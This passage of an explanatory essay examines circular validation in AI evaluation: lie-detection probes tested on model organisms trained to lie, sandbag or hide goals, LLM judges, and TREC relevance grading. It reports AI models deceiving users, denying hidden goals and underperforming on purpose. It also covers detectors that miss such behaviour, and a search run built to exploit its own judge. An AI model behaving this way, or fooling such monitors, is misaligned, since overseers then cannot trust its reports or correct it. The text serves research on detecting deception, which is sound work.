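Every version of the comparison shows a large fall, but the exact size of each fall is uncertain. Cooney and colleagues say that the comparison uses the same underlying models, but their results for the two Qwen models don't match the prompted medians. On those models, the Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88, and the unrelated-questions classifier scored 0.76 and 0.80.

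The Did-You-Lie probe and the Apollo probe have the same AUROC on trained lies, but the Did-You-Lie probe has a higher balanced accuracy, 0.65 against 0.52. Unlike AUROC, balanced accuracy depends on the alarm threshold, which the researchers set so that each detector flagged 1% of responses to a set of ordinary instructions. If the scores of lies and of honest answers follow normal distributions with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.75 means that their averages are 0.95 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1% of honest answers would then catch only about 9% of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54, while the best threshold would give 0.68. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy is close to the first figure and the Did-You-Lie probe's is close to the second. Much of the difference between them may therefore come from the threshold, and the Apollo probe retained more information about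 lying than its near-chance balanced accuracy suggests.

To find out whether training had caused the fall, the team gave the gender organisms' system prompts to a Qwen model without this training. The Did-You-Lie probe detected these prompted lies well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85. The Apollo probe scored 0.50 and the unrelated-questions classifier 0.51, so those two failed on this kind of lie even without training. Something about the trained model must have caused the Did-You-Lie probe's fall. Training may have changed how the model represents a lie, or the trained model may not have believed that it was lying.

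The LLM judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on lies from the trained model organisms, compared with 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies from the two original Qwen models. Cooney and colleagues attribute its strong result partly to their verification. They trained the organisms to write down their hidden beliefs, then discarded transcripts where the belief didn't appear. The judge looks for lies in that same text. Suppose an organism tells 1,000 lies, and its belief is visible in the reasoning for 600 of them. If the judge catches 540 of those 600, the measured detection rate is 90%. If it would catch none of the 400 discarded lies, the true rate is 54%.

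The test is only partly circular, because the judge could have misread the reasoning and sometimes did. Its score is good evidence that a language model can recognize a lie when the liar writes down the truth first, but poor evidence about how well it would detect lies from models that don't write down the truth.

### Verifying a belief is itself lie detection

Cooney and colleagues make a more general point, which they credit to Smith and colleagues. To label a statement as a lie, a researcher has to show that the model believes the opposite, and showing this is already a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore contain only lies that some method has already caught. If v is the share of lies that researchers can verify, then

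share of all lies caught = v × (share of verified lies caught) + (1 − v) × (share of unverified lies caught)

A test measures only the share of verified lies that a detector catches. If it catches 80% of them and researchers can verify half of all lies, it may catch between 40% and 90% of lies overall. If they can verify 90%, the range narrows to between 72% and 82%. But to estimate what share of lies they can verify, researchers would have to count the ones they can't, which would require another lie detector.

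This problem also affects detectors that never read the chain of thought. Cooney and colleagues suggest that lies one method can detect may be easier for other methods to detect too. If so, even the low scores in the table are higher than they would be on a random sample of lies.

Verification is less circular when it takes place in a different setting from the lie. The French translations can show that an organism assumes its user is a woman, independently of what the model writes when asked about gender directly. They could also have contradicted the intended belief. One of the older gender organisms failed a test of this kind: its developers had trained it to treat the user as a woman, but it assumed a man 23% of the time. Such tests are still better evidence about an organism in general than about a single statement, because a belief that guides a translation may not affect the model's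 answer to a question about itself.

### A threshold error in the original Apollo probe

Cooney and colleagues also found a different kind of mistake, in how a detection threshold was set. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported that their probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. The probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens, so the threshold should be a value that the averages of 1% of honest responses exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens of all honest responses and used a value that 1% of individual tokens exceed. After Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of deceptive responses caught in the role-play test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

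Pooling tokens can lower the threshold because long responses contribute more of them. Suppose 98 honest responses have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and two have only 5 tokens each, all scoring 0.8. The two short ones make up 2% of the responses but only 0.1% of the tokens. A threshold based on responses has to be 0.8 to keep false alarms below 1%, while one based on tokens can be just above 0.1. The lower threshold catches more lies but also flags both short responses, so the false-alarm rate per response is 2%.

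This error is in where the researchers set the alarm threshold, which is a separate problem from circular validation. Correcting it changes neither the labels nor the AUROC, so the labels are no more independent than before. The 73.2% still comes from role-play, and Smith and colleagues' doubts about role-play apply to it as much as to the 96%.

### A retest with stronger probes

Four months later, probes did considerably better on some of the same organisms. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes mainly on transcripts in which the assistant contradicts something stated earlier in the conversation, then tested them on the seven organisms built from the newer Qwen model. They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, and it denied having either. Before scoring a denial, they removed the chain of thought and added the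 question "Did you respond truthfully?" Their main probe had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.94 on six organisms and 0.63 on the seventh, the mathematics sandbagger.

The labels again depended on the chain of thought. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept a false denial only if a chain-of-thought monitor had flagged it, and a true denial only if the monitor had not. The probe had no access to the chain of thought, so it wasn't simply copying the label. But the test still leaves out lies the model told without writing the truth in its chain of thought.

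A probe could also have succeeded by detecting a topic that featured heavily in the organism's training. For example, the gender organism's false denials are all about gender. An eighth organism helps test this explanation. Its developers trained it to promote a fictional company, Bird Labs, to paying customers and to behave normally toward free users. It denied having this goal to both groups, but only the denials to paying customers were lies. The probe separated those lies from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.745 for free users.

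The drop shows that the topic can't account for the whole signal. But if the denials to free users were honest, a pure lie detector should have scored about 0.5 on them. The actual score of 0.745 suggests that the topic, or some other trace of the training, still raised it. Alternatively, the model may partly retain the goal when it talks to free users.

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe may have scored low on the mathematics sandbagger because the model doesn't believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it, rather than because of a flaw in the probe. They note that this model tends to reason "I am trained to" underperform, while other organisms state their beliefs directly. An independent method, in which a second language model answers questions about the first one's activations, also did worst on this organism. When they put an example of the underperformance into the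 conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93.

I find that last result less helpful than it looks. When the example is in the conversation, the denial contradicts something stated earlier, and the probe was trained to detect that kind of falsehood. The experiment shows that the probe works on such a denial, but not what the model believed without the example. Cooney and colleagues had counted the same type of model organism as their best case because it reasoned so consistently about underperforming. Both teams could be right, since a model may act on a goal while solving problems but not connect that goal with a question about itself. But if researchers question a label mainly when their detector disagrees with it, they will mostly correct errors that count against the detector, and its score will be too high.

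### When a correlate of lying is enough

A detector may be useful even if it responds to something that merely accompanies lying, such as misbehavior in general. Cooney and colleagues call this the *weak hope* for lie detection. In an audit, investigators could use an alarm to decide where to look, then confirm or dismiss the suspicion with other evidence. The *strong hope* is that a detector could support a confident claim about what a model believes, for example that there is less than a 5% chance that it has some hidden goal. They think the weak hope is plausible but the strong hope is far from achievable.

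The likelihood ratio shows how different the two demands are. With a threshold meant to allow 2% false alarms, Hollinsworth and colleagues' main probe caught a median of 40% of the lies across the eight organisms. An alarm is then about 20 times as likely after a lie as after an honest answer. If 1 answer in 100 is a lie, an alarm raises the chance from 1% to about 17%, which is a good reason to investigate. Silence is much less informative, because the probe stays silent after 60% of lies and 98% of honest answers. An investigator who began with even odds that the model was lying would still put the chance at 38%. Asking more questions would help only if the probe's mistakes on them were unrelated, which is unlikely when they all concern the same goal. (These calculations take the labels at face value.)

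The weak hope also makes validation easier. Cooney and colleagues point out that a test may then need to show only that a model organism carries out some harmful behavior, which researchers can observe without establishing what the model believes. The engineer with the server agent could test a probe against reports that contradict the state of the servers, and use its alarms to decide which jobs to inspect. She would learn how often a flagged job contains a false report, whether or not the agent believed what it wrote.

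A correlate of lying in one model may be absent from another. The sleeper agents' trigger left such a strong trace that even a random direction could detect it by luck, and a probe that relies on this trace could miss a model that learned to deceive some other way. Cooney and colleagues add that a model might have a harmful goal without being aware of it. It could then deny the goal honestly, and even a perfect lie detector would not flag the denial.

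## Language models as judges: labels inherited from how the answers were generated

The most accurate lie detector in the UK AI Security Institute's tests was an LLM judge. Developers more often use such language models to grade the quality of answers. A judge may score one answer at a time or pick the better of two answers to the same question. It is much cheaper and faster than a human grader, and developers use its judgments to compare systems and to train new ones.

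Developers check a judge by running it on answers that already have labels and reporting how often its verdicts match the labels. Several public label sets exist for this. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers people voted for. RewardBench pairs a "chosen" answer with a "rejected" one, and developers use it to test reward models, which score a language model's answers during training.

### Labels fixed by how an answer was made

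Suppose the engineer with the server agent wants a judge that can distinguish accurate reports from ones that overstate what the agent achieved. For each of 500 jobs, she asks a language model to write a careful report and then a second version that exaggerates. She labels the careful one "better" without reading either. Her labels may all be correct, but careful reports contain qualifications, which nearly always make them longer. A program that picks the longer report will therefore match almost all her labels, even though it doesn't check whether any report is accurate.

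Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in the preprint *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, call a label *provenance-inherited* when it is determined entirely by the condition that produced the answer, such as the model that wrote it, the prompt that model received, or the answer's place in a pair. The alternative is a label from someone who read the answer without knowing that condition. The definition concerns only how the label was assigned, so a provenance-inherited label can be correct and still be useless for validation.

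Chen and colleagues started from two findings that seemed to conflict. An audit of 21 judges, covering about 541,000 judgments, had found almost no bias toward long answers. Yet on one set of labeled scientific claims, a rule based only on length matched the labels better than a judge did. Both findings can be true because the second comes from a fault in the labels, not in the judge.

They propose measuring how much a label set could reveal about a judge, which they call its *validation power*:

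validation power = human ceiling − agreement of the best surface predictor

The human ceiling is how well people agree with the labels when they see the same material as the judge. A *surface predictor* is a baseline that sees only features such as length or formatting. Both terms are corrected for chance, as in the kappa coefficient. If the validation power is close to zero, a program that ignores the content does about as well as people can, so even a very high score doesn't show whether the judge uses the content.

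Chen and colleagues measured only the second term. They report no human ceiling, and therefore no validation power, for any of the sets they audited.

### What surface predictors can recover

They used three surface predictors. The first sees only the number of words in an answer. The second sees ten simple statistics, such as counts of punctuation marks and line breaks and the rate of hedging words. The third sees short sequences of characters. Each is a logistic regression fitted to part of a label set and tested on the rest. Chen and colleagues ran them both on single answers and on pairs:

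| Label set | Source of the labels | Single answers (kappa) | Pairs (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | role in the pair | 0.30 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | role in the pair | 0.20 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | role in the pair | 0.22 | 54.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | human ratings | 0.07 | no pairs |
| MT-Bench | human votes | 0.30 | 67.4% |
| Scientific claims | role in the pair | 0.99 | 99.6% |

The last set is the most extreme case, with a surface predictor whose kappa is 0.993, so its validation power can't exceed 0.007 whatever the human ceiling is. Some of the preprint's authors also helped build this set, as they disclose. The set shows that the failure can be almost total, but not that it is common.

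On the four public sets with pairs, surface predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, against 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues say that these sets looked sound when tested on single answers and that testing on pairs revealed the problem. But the two columns use different scales, kappa for single answers and accuracy for pairs. On RewardBench and RM-Bench, where half the answers are "chosen" and half "rejected", a kappa of 0.30 corresponds to an accuracy of about 65% and a kappa of 0.22 to about 61%. A program could apply the single-answer predictor to both answers in a pair and pick one at random when the verdicts are the same. It would always get the pair right when both verdicts are right, half the time when one is right, and never when both are wrong. Its accuracy on pairs would therefore equal its accuracy on single answers, and both figures are higher than those in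 the last column. The range of 55% to 67% probably understates how well surface features can predict the labels.

In another respect, the figures may overstate the danger. The predictors learned each set's quirks from its own labels, which a judge that has never seen those labels can't do. When Chen and colleagues tried to train a predictor on one set and test it on another, only 2 of the 20 possible combinations had compatible labels, and in those two kappa fell to 0.16 and 0.11. A judge that scores 65% on RewardBench isn't necessarily relying on surface features, though 65% is still not an impressive score.

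A simple preference for short or long answers needs no training, however, and RewardBench rewards one. Its designers knew that judges tend to favor longer answers, so they tried to make the chosen answers no longer than the rejected ones. In the released set, the chosen answer is the longer one in 40.3% of pairs, so the rule "pick the shorter answer" is right in 59.7%. The control reversed the bias instead of removing it. A judge that likes brevity gains points, and one that likes long answers loses them, even if both are equally good at recognizing quality. (Chen and colleagues add that the bias kept its original size, but they give no figure for the set without the control.)

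RM-Bench instead includes each answer at three deliberate levels of style, so style varies among both the good answers and the bad ones. Its 54.7% is the lowest figure for pairs, and it also does better than RewardBench on the single-answer results, at 61% against 65%.

Chen and colleagues expected the human votes in MT-Bench to be harder to recover from an answer's surface features than a role in a pair, because votes are less directly tied to how an answer was generated. The votes were instead the easiest labels to recover among the public sets, at 67.4%. Chen and colleagues say that either their definition is incomplete or people's preferences on this task are largely preferences about length, but they can't tell which.

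People might also prefer longer answers because a longer reply to an open question may cover more of what they asked, in which case length is a real sign of quality. A surface predictor's success is therefore a reason to investigate the labels, but it doesn't prove that they are faulty. The same was true of Hagmann and Riezler's test for circular inputs.

### Changing a claim to see whether the verdict changes

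Chen and colleagues also built a test for judges that doesn't inherit its labels. The judge must decide whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose a study supports the sentence "The drug may lower blood pressure in older men." Replacing "older men" with "adults" makes the claim too broad, and deleting "may" makes it too confident. Moving "in older men" to the front of the sentence changes neither the claim's scope nor its confidence. A good judge should change its verdict after either of the first two edits but not after the third.

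*Invariance* is the share of harmless edits after which the judge keeps its verdict, and *sensitivity* is the share of meaningful edits after which the judge changes it. A developer needs to measure both, because a judge that gives every sentence the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. It would pass any test that checks only for bias from length or formatting.

One language model wrote the edits and a model from a different family checked them, but people decided whether each edit had changed what the sentence claimed. Three annotators saw 478 pairs of sentences with the evidence, in random order, without knowing which sentence had been edited. Chen and colleagues kept a pair only if most of the annotators agreed with the edit's intended effect. This left 246 of the 288 meaningful edits and 96 of the 190 harmless ones. The study lost two whole categories of harmless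 edit, both of which lengthened sentences, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the extra words changed the claim.

An earlier version of the test shows why the human labels were necessary. It kept an edit only if the checking model agreed that the edit had made the claim stronger. That model rejected all 12 of 12 sound edits that made a claim more confident, each time detecting the change but classing it as unimportant. A test built this way would have contained only changes that a language model treats as important, so every judge would have looked more sensitive than it was. Researchers who test lie detectors only on lies they could verify have the same problem.

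Seven judges from different companies then graded the sentences. Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts with a cut-off chosen for each judge to keep its invariance at 0.90 or higher. Invariance averaged 0.945 and sensitivity averaged 0.319. The high invariance is partly a result of that choice. The test also no longer included the edits that add length, the surface feature most likely to sway a judge.

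The sensitivity is more informative. The judges changed their verdicts about six times as often after meaningful edits (32%) as after harmless ones (5.5%). They were responding to what they were meant to measure, but they missed about two-thirds of the meaningful edits. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, missed 44%, and Llama 4 Scout missed 91%. Some of these misses may come from the cut-off, because a judge can lower its grade without crossing it. Most of the seven judges were small, inexpensive models, and the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

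All seven judges detected broader claims more often than more confident ones, with average sensitivities of 0.383 and 0.262. They detected deleted hedges such as "may" least often, 21% of the time.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that nobody had reported this weakness because the public label sets were too easy to predict from surface features. But those sets mostly record which answer is better overall, so they might have missed the weakness even with perfect labels. The preprint's abstract also reports how the two kinds of overstatement respond when a model is told to be accurate, while the body lists that experiment as not yet measured.

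### Search engines built with the judge that grades them

Even a soundly validated judge can lose its independence if developers later build it into the systems it grades. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes this danger in the evaluation of search engines and compares it to defining the right answers with BM25, a standard formula for ranking documents by keywords. If the ten documents that BM25 ranks highest count as relevant by definition, BM25 will get a perfect score for its top ten. Nobody would accept that test, but a test in which one language model both ranks the documents and grades the ranking has the same structure.

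The best evidence comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Research teams submit "runs", their systems' results for a shared list of queries, and human assessors traditionally decide which documents are relevant. In 2024 one TREC track also used UMBRELA, a program that prompts a language model to grade how relevant a passage is to a query. *UMBRELA* (2024) had reported only "fair" agreement between the program's labels and human ones, but TREC mainly uses labels to rank systems, and individual errors can cancel out when scores are averaged.

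TREC researchers compare two rankings by Kendall's tau (τ), which is 1 if the rankings agree about every pair of systems and −1 if they disagree about every pair. The share of pairs in the opposite order is therefore (1 − τ)/2. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) used the 27 queries that people had fully judged to rank the 2024 runs twice, once by human labels and once by UMBRELA's. The two rankings had a τ of 0.89, and the study concluded that UMBRELA could replace the human assessors.

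Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, pointing out that very weak systems are easy to rank, which raises τ. Among the best 20 systems, where a researcher would look for progress, τ was only 0.51, so the two methods ordered roughly a quarter of the pairs differently.

Clarke's team designed one run to exploit the judge. They collected the top documents from 15 preliminary runs, asked GPT-4o to grade them, and ranked them mainly by its grades. The run came 5th by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human ones. The team had used a different published prompt from UMBRELA's, so keeping the exact wording of the judge's prompt secret wouldn't have prevented this.

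Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team adopted the judge, by sorting the passages in each run by UMBRELA's grades. This also improved the results by human labels, so developers have a legitimate reason to do it. But when UMBRELA's grades are also the labels, a run sorted this way loses points only for good passages it failed to retrieve, so it scores almost perfectly. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels on NDCG, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a system puts the most relevant results first.

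Among the top 60 systems, sorting by the judge's grades lowered τ from 0.84 to 0.63. This drop is weaker evidence of circularity than the inflated scores, because giving every system the same final step also makes the systems more alike, and similar systems are harder to rank reliably with only 27 queries. Among the best 20, where the two methods already disagreed a good deal, τ fell only from 0.51 to 0.44. It is probably worse for a competition when only some teams use the judge than when all of them do, as in the simulation, because those teams gain an advantage over the others, as the run that came 5th instead of 28th did.

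Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, argue that disagreement with human labels doesn't prove a judge wrong. Many human assessors are themselves third parties who never needed the information and have to guess what the searcher wanted. Thomas and colleagues reserve "gold" for the judgments of a qualified person who needed the information. They cite earlier research in which a language model agreed with such judgments more often than third-party human assessors did.

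This is a fair reply to the disagreement over ordinary runs, since either side could be at fault. But it doesn't address a run sorted by the judge's own grades, which would score close to 1 even if the grades were poor. Thomas and colleagues accept this. They say an evaluation has to be closer to what searchers want than the system it measures, and that evaluators used to ensure this with more time, more information and human assessors. That advantage is lost when the system contains the judge. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) tested the reverse case by using ranking programs as judges, and they matched or beat UMBRELA in roughly 40% to 50% of cases.

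### Model-written material in human labels

More recent TREC results are mixed. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) compared automatic and human rankings of systems that help readers judge whether news is trustworthy. τ was 0.68 on one task (33 runs) and 0.87 on the other (26 runs). These figures describe systems submitted in 2025, and Dietz and colleagues argue in their 2025 paper that a judge that ranks existing systems well may fail on later ones, particularly if their developers have borrowed from the judge.

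Human labels can also depend on language models. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors graded passages for long, complicated requests. GPT-4.1 nano split each request into simpler parts, GPT-4.1 revised the list, and people reviewed it and edited it where necessary. An assessor then gave a passage 2 points if it covered one part of the request, 3 if it covered two or three, and 4 if it covered more. The automatic judge received the same list and scale. High agreement would show that the judge can apply this list much as a person does, but not whether the list left out something the user cared about.

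In another track that year, participants predicted which language models would answer a question well. The organizers had planned for NIST assessors to label the models' answers. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST instead supplied correct answers for 37 of the 50 questions, and GPT-5 graded each model's response against them. These labels are more independent than GPT-5's unaided grades would be, because a human answer can contradict the one GPT-5 would give, but they still depend on GPT-5 to determine whether a response matches.

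Even an answer key written by people can be compromised if a language model can guess what is in it. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that write reports with citations. For each report, assessors had written 10 to 20 questions with answers, without help from a language model, to list the facts it should contain. A judge then checked how many of those facts appeared. The researchers built a report writer that works in a similar way, by drafting its own list of important questions and finding sentences that answer them. Some of its questions matched the assessors' hidden ones. With access to parts of the evaluation, such as the judge's prompts or the assessors' list, this kind of system could reach nearly perfect scores.

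A system that writes reports should work out what the reader wants to know, so one that predicts the questions on the assessors' list may simply be doing the task well. Its score becomes misleading if the system neglects everything the list doesn't cover, such as readability, or if the same model produces both the list and the system's guesses. The second problem is increasingly likely as evaluators let language models draft the lists.

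### Synthetic labels and how people can check them

There is still a good case for labels based on how a text was made, because human labels are expensive and hardly exist for many languages. Thomas and colleagues recommend making an output worse in a controlled way, for example by adding factual errors or removing sources, then checking whether the evaluation detects the change. They consider such labels as good as gold-standard labels only when the goal is well defined. For example, if a news search should always prefer the latest version of a story, a newer version is better by definition. For a more subjective goal such as relevance, a valid evaluation may correctly disagree with the constructed label.

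Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) tested whether synthetic labels could replace human ones for choosing among metrics in *LLM as a Meta-Judge*. The metrics compare a generated text with a reference text. BLEU, for example, counts the word sequences they share. The researchers gave a language model a reference text and asked it to write versions at six levels of damage, from a faithful paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5). Each version's label is the level they asked for, which makes it provenance-inherited, since nobody reads the text to judge how bad it is.

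They then checked the labels in three steps:

1. For each metric, they calculated how well its scores tracked the damage levels.
2. They calculated how well the same metric's scores tracked human judgments on an existing benchmark.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between these two sets of results across all the metrics, which they call the *meta-correlation*.

A high meta-correlation means that the synthetic labels rank the metrics in nearly the same order as people do. The synthetic labels could fail this test, and in some cases they did. For answers to questions in Czech, the meta-correlation ranged from 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model and prompt used to damage the answers. For summaries it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, and for translation from English into Czech from 0.28 to 0.49.

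Some of the high meta-correlations need discounting. The figure for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation reached 0.95, but one family of metrics could not process Cyrillic letters properly, and any sensible set of labels would have ranked it last. Eigler and colleagues also had only seven basic metrics, which they ran with various settings to get enough data points. Versions of one metric tend to succeed or fail together, so a high meta-correlation may mostly reflect a few large differences between families. Meta-correlation also compares only the order of the metrics. If heavily damaged texts were shorter, every length-sensitive metric would score too well on the synthetic data, but the order might barely change.

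The human data supports the synthetic labels only for tasks and languages where people have already judged outputs, which is where developers need synthetic labels least. Eigler and colleagues accept that a new task or language may require a small set of human judgments first. Their results differed widely between tasks, which suggests that this check is necessary. For example, good results on questions in Czech did not carry over to translation into Czech.

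They consider circularity a critical problem mainly when the model that damages the texts is also the judge being tested. Their experiments avoided this because none of their metrics was an LLM judge. If the engineer used one model both to write exaggerated reports and to grade them, her test would contain only the kinds of exaggeration that model can produce.

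## What the cases share, and when a circular check is still useful

In each of the five cases, something that shaped the metric also shaped the test. An engineer who uses one model both to write exaggerated reports and to grade them makes much the same mistake as a neuroscientist who chooses voxels and tests them on the same scans.

| Case | What went into the metric | How the same thing reached the label or test | What happened without the link | Would fresh data expose it? |
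|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain imaging | Voxels that responded best in one set of scans | The same scans, with the same noise, served as the test | Accuracy at decoding the task fell from over 90% to chance | Yes |
| Sepsis and patent search | Blood tests, doctors' orders, patent citations | The labeling rule used them too | Patent search fell from an F1 of 100% to 75.9%, Epic's first model from an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.47 | No, if the same rule labels it |
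| Probes | Activations that carry traces of an instruction or a format | The instruction or the prompt's source determined the label | AUROC for sandbagging fell from 0.89 to 0.51 | No, if the prompts follow the same pattern |
| Deception detectors | Instructions to lie, or the chain of thought | Instructions produced the lies, or researchers kept only lies that the chain of thought revealed | The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52 on lies that no prompt requested; nobody has cut the link to the chain of thought | No, if researchers verify the new lies in the same way |
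| LLM judges | A language model's grades, or features such as length | The judge's grades became the labels, or one process fixed both length and label | A search run fell from 5th to 28th place under human labels | No, if the same judge or process supplies the labels |

### Complete and partial circles

Validation is fully circular when the label and the design agree on every example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, studied such a case in a simple game. The system prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the other value.

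Jayabahu trained probes on the ally conversations to read the true value from the model's activations. With an ally, the true value is always the same as the answer the model is supposed to give, so a probe could have learned to detect either one. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*. Collecting more ally conversations or holding some out for testing would not show which one a probe had learned.

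Rival conversations can distinguish a probe for the true value from a probe for the expected answer. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma model for deceiving rivals until it gave them the false value every time. On its rival conversations, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value. A probe for the expected answer would get the same figure, because the expected answer to a rival is always the opposite of the truth, so the score alone doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth. Probes trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, so the true value was still readable. (These probes had about twice as many training examples, and since the prompt states the value, they may have been reading a retained copy of it.) In a separate experiment on a Llama model, two probes got every held-out ally conversation right, but one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986 on the same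 rival conversations.

Most of the cases in the table are only partly circular. Epic's first model used vital signs as well as doctors' orders, so it could have predicted some cases without the orders. A good score against a partly circular label is some evidence for the metric, but how much depends on how closely the label is tied to the metric, which people often don't know. Chen and colleagues have designed, but not yet carried out, a way to measure this for their scientific claims, where surface features alone matched 99.6% of the labels. Three annotators would each relabel the sentences one at a time, in random order, without knowing which half of a pair each came from. Comparing a judge's accuracy on the old and new labels would show how much the old ones had inflated it.

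Some cases of circular validation leave signs in the data. For example, a model that uses only bilirubin reproduces every liver score, and random numbers "decode" a subject's task as well as brain scans do. Other cases show up only in records of how people made the labels, because nothing in a list of ranked documents shows that GPT-4o ranked them, and a finished set of verified lies doesn't include the ones researchers discarded. Signs in the data still need to be checked against such records.

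### A shared component in the score and the label

A small model shows how much agreement a shared design can produce. Let C be the construct and D the shared design component, such as an instruction that influences both the metric and the label. Suppose C and D are unrelated, each has variance 1, and both score and label depend on them in the same way:

score = 0.3 C + 0.8 D + noise

label = 0.3 C + 0.8 D + separate noise

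If the noise brings each total variance to 1, the correlation between score and label is the product of their weights on C plus the product of their weights on D:

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.09 + 0.64 = 0.73

Holding D fixed removes 0.64 from each variance and leaves 0.36. The remaining covariance is 0.09, so the correlation falls to 0.09/0.36, or 0.25. If noise replaces C in both formulas, neither the score nor the label depends on the construct, but they still correlate at 0.64.

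An investigator can't tell from the correlation of 0.73 whether the score and label agree mainly because of C or mainly because of D. The score in the example correlates with C at only 0.3. A score and label with weights of about 0.85 on C and none on D would also correlate at 0.73, and that score would be an excellent metric.

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports experiments that resemble both changes to the formula, with D as the identity of the model. The researchers trained probes on deceptive and honest text to detect sandbagging. The probes caught 89% of the sandbagging when the test mixed text from different models, but 2% when the researchers held the model fixed. The probes could also tell two sets of honest text apart if different models had written them.

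Holding D fixed works only if D and C can vary separately. They can't in Jayabahu's ally conversations, because fixing the expected answer also fixes the true value. A milder problem arises when D is related to C, as length may be to quality. Comparing only answers of equal length then removes some of the differences in quality that a judge should detect.

D can also lower the correlation. If the label had a weight of −0.8 on D, the correlation would be 0.09 − 0.64, or −0.55, even though both the score and the label contain the construct. This is why a judge that favors long answers scores lower on RewardBench.

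The model also explains why fresh data helped only in brain imaging. There, D was noise, which differs in every new set of scans. A labeling rule or an instruction stays the same in new data, so its contribution stays the same too.

Riezler and Hagmann, in *Validity*, cite a definition from psychology under which a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it *cause* differences in the test's results. The correlation of 0.73 arises mostly because D influences both the score and the label, so it provides little evidence about whether C influences the score.

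### Why averaging raters doesn't remove a shared bias

Someone who distrusts one LLM judge may average several. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, show what this can and can't fix. They asked nine language models from three companies how far generative AI could speed up 44 kinds of task in each of 25 groups of occupations, which made 1,100 combinations. They describe each rating as a sum:

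rating = true exposure + bias common to all raters + bias of this rater + random error

Averaging reduces the last two terms, because different raters' errors partly cancel, but it doesn't reduce the common bias. Henseke and colleagues found that about three-quarters of the variance in a single rating reflected differences between tasks and occupations on which the raters agreed. This share, called the *reliability*, rose to 0.96 for the average of all nine ratings. But the raters could agree because of true exposure or because of a shared mistake, and we can't tell which from the nine ratings alone.

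Suppose that of every 100 units of variance in one model's ratings, 45 come from true exposure, 30 from a bias that all the models share and that is unrelated to exposure, and 25 from errors specific to that model. The ratings then correlate with true exposure at √0.45, or 0.67. Averaging nine models reduces the variance from model-specific errors to about 2.8 units and raises the correlation to 0.76. Averaging infinitely many would raise it only to 0.77. A reader who saw the reliability of 0.96 might think the measurement nearly perfect.

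LLM judges seem to share some weaknesses. For example, all seven of Chen and colleagues' judges had trouble with overconfident claims, and averaging their grades would probably preserve that weakness.

Human reports may not solve the problem either. Henseke and colleagues compared their index with workers' reports of using AI and found an AUROC of 0.72. But the models learned from text about what AI can do, and workers hear the same public discussion. If AI for problem-solving gets a lot of publicity, models may overrate AI for that task, and workers may be quick to call their problem-solving software "AI" while overlooking the AI that corrects their grammar. The two measures would then agree partly because of the publicity. This requires both a common bias in the models and a related error in the workers' answers, and Henseke and colleagues say they can establish neither. They therefore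 also looked at pay and job advertisements, which don't depend on what workers call AI.

### Whether evidence used in building a metric can support it

A rule against shared components could easily become too strict. Engineers routinely use labeled examples to tune metrics, and philosophers have long disagreed about whether evidence used to build a hypothesis can also support it. According to *Use-Novelty, Severity and a Systematic Neglect of Relevant Alternatives*, Zahar and Worrall proposed the notion of *use-novel* evidence, which is evidence that wasn't used to build the hypothesis, in the 1970s. On their view, evidence doesn't support a hypothesis deliberately constructed to fit it.

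Worrall's 2010 account is more precise. If someone already accepts a general theory and uses data to work out a specific version of it, the data support the specific version, usually as strongly as any data could, but give no support to the general theory. Suppose the engineer with the server agent assumes that omitting commands is a sign of deception and uses labeled jobs to choose her alert threshold. In Worrall's view, the labels can show that 0.4 is the right threshold, but not that omission is a sign of deception. This fits her circular labels well, because her annotators followed a two-fifths rule and their labels could reveal only that rule.

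Climate scientists have the same argument about tuning. Aerosols, small particles that come partly from industry, cool the climate by an amount that is hard to calculate from physics, so modelers choose the value that best fits past temperatures. Many climate scientists say that a good fit to those temperatures can't then increase confidence in the model. In *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, Steele and Werndl (2013) reply that on a Bayesian account it can. They treat a general model as a family of specific versions, one for each possible setting. The probability of the data under the family is the average of its probability under each version, weighted by how plausible that version was beforehand. The same data can then both favor one version within a family and favor one family over another.

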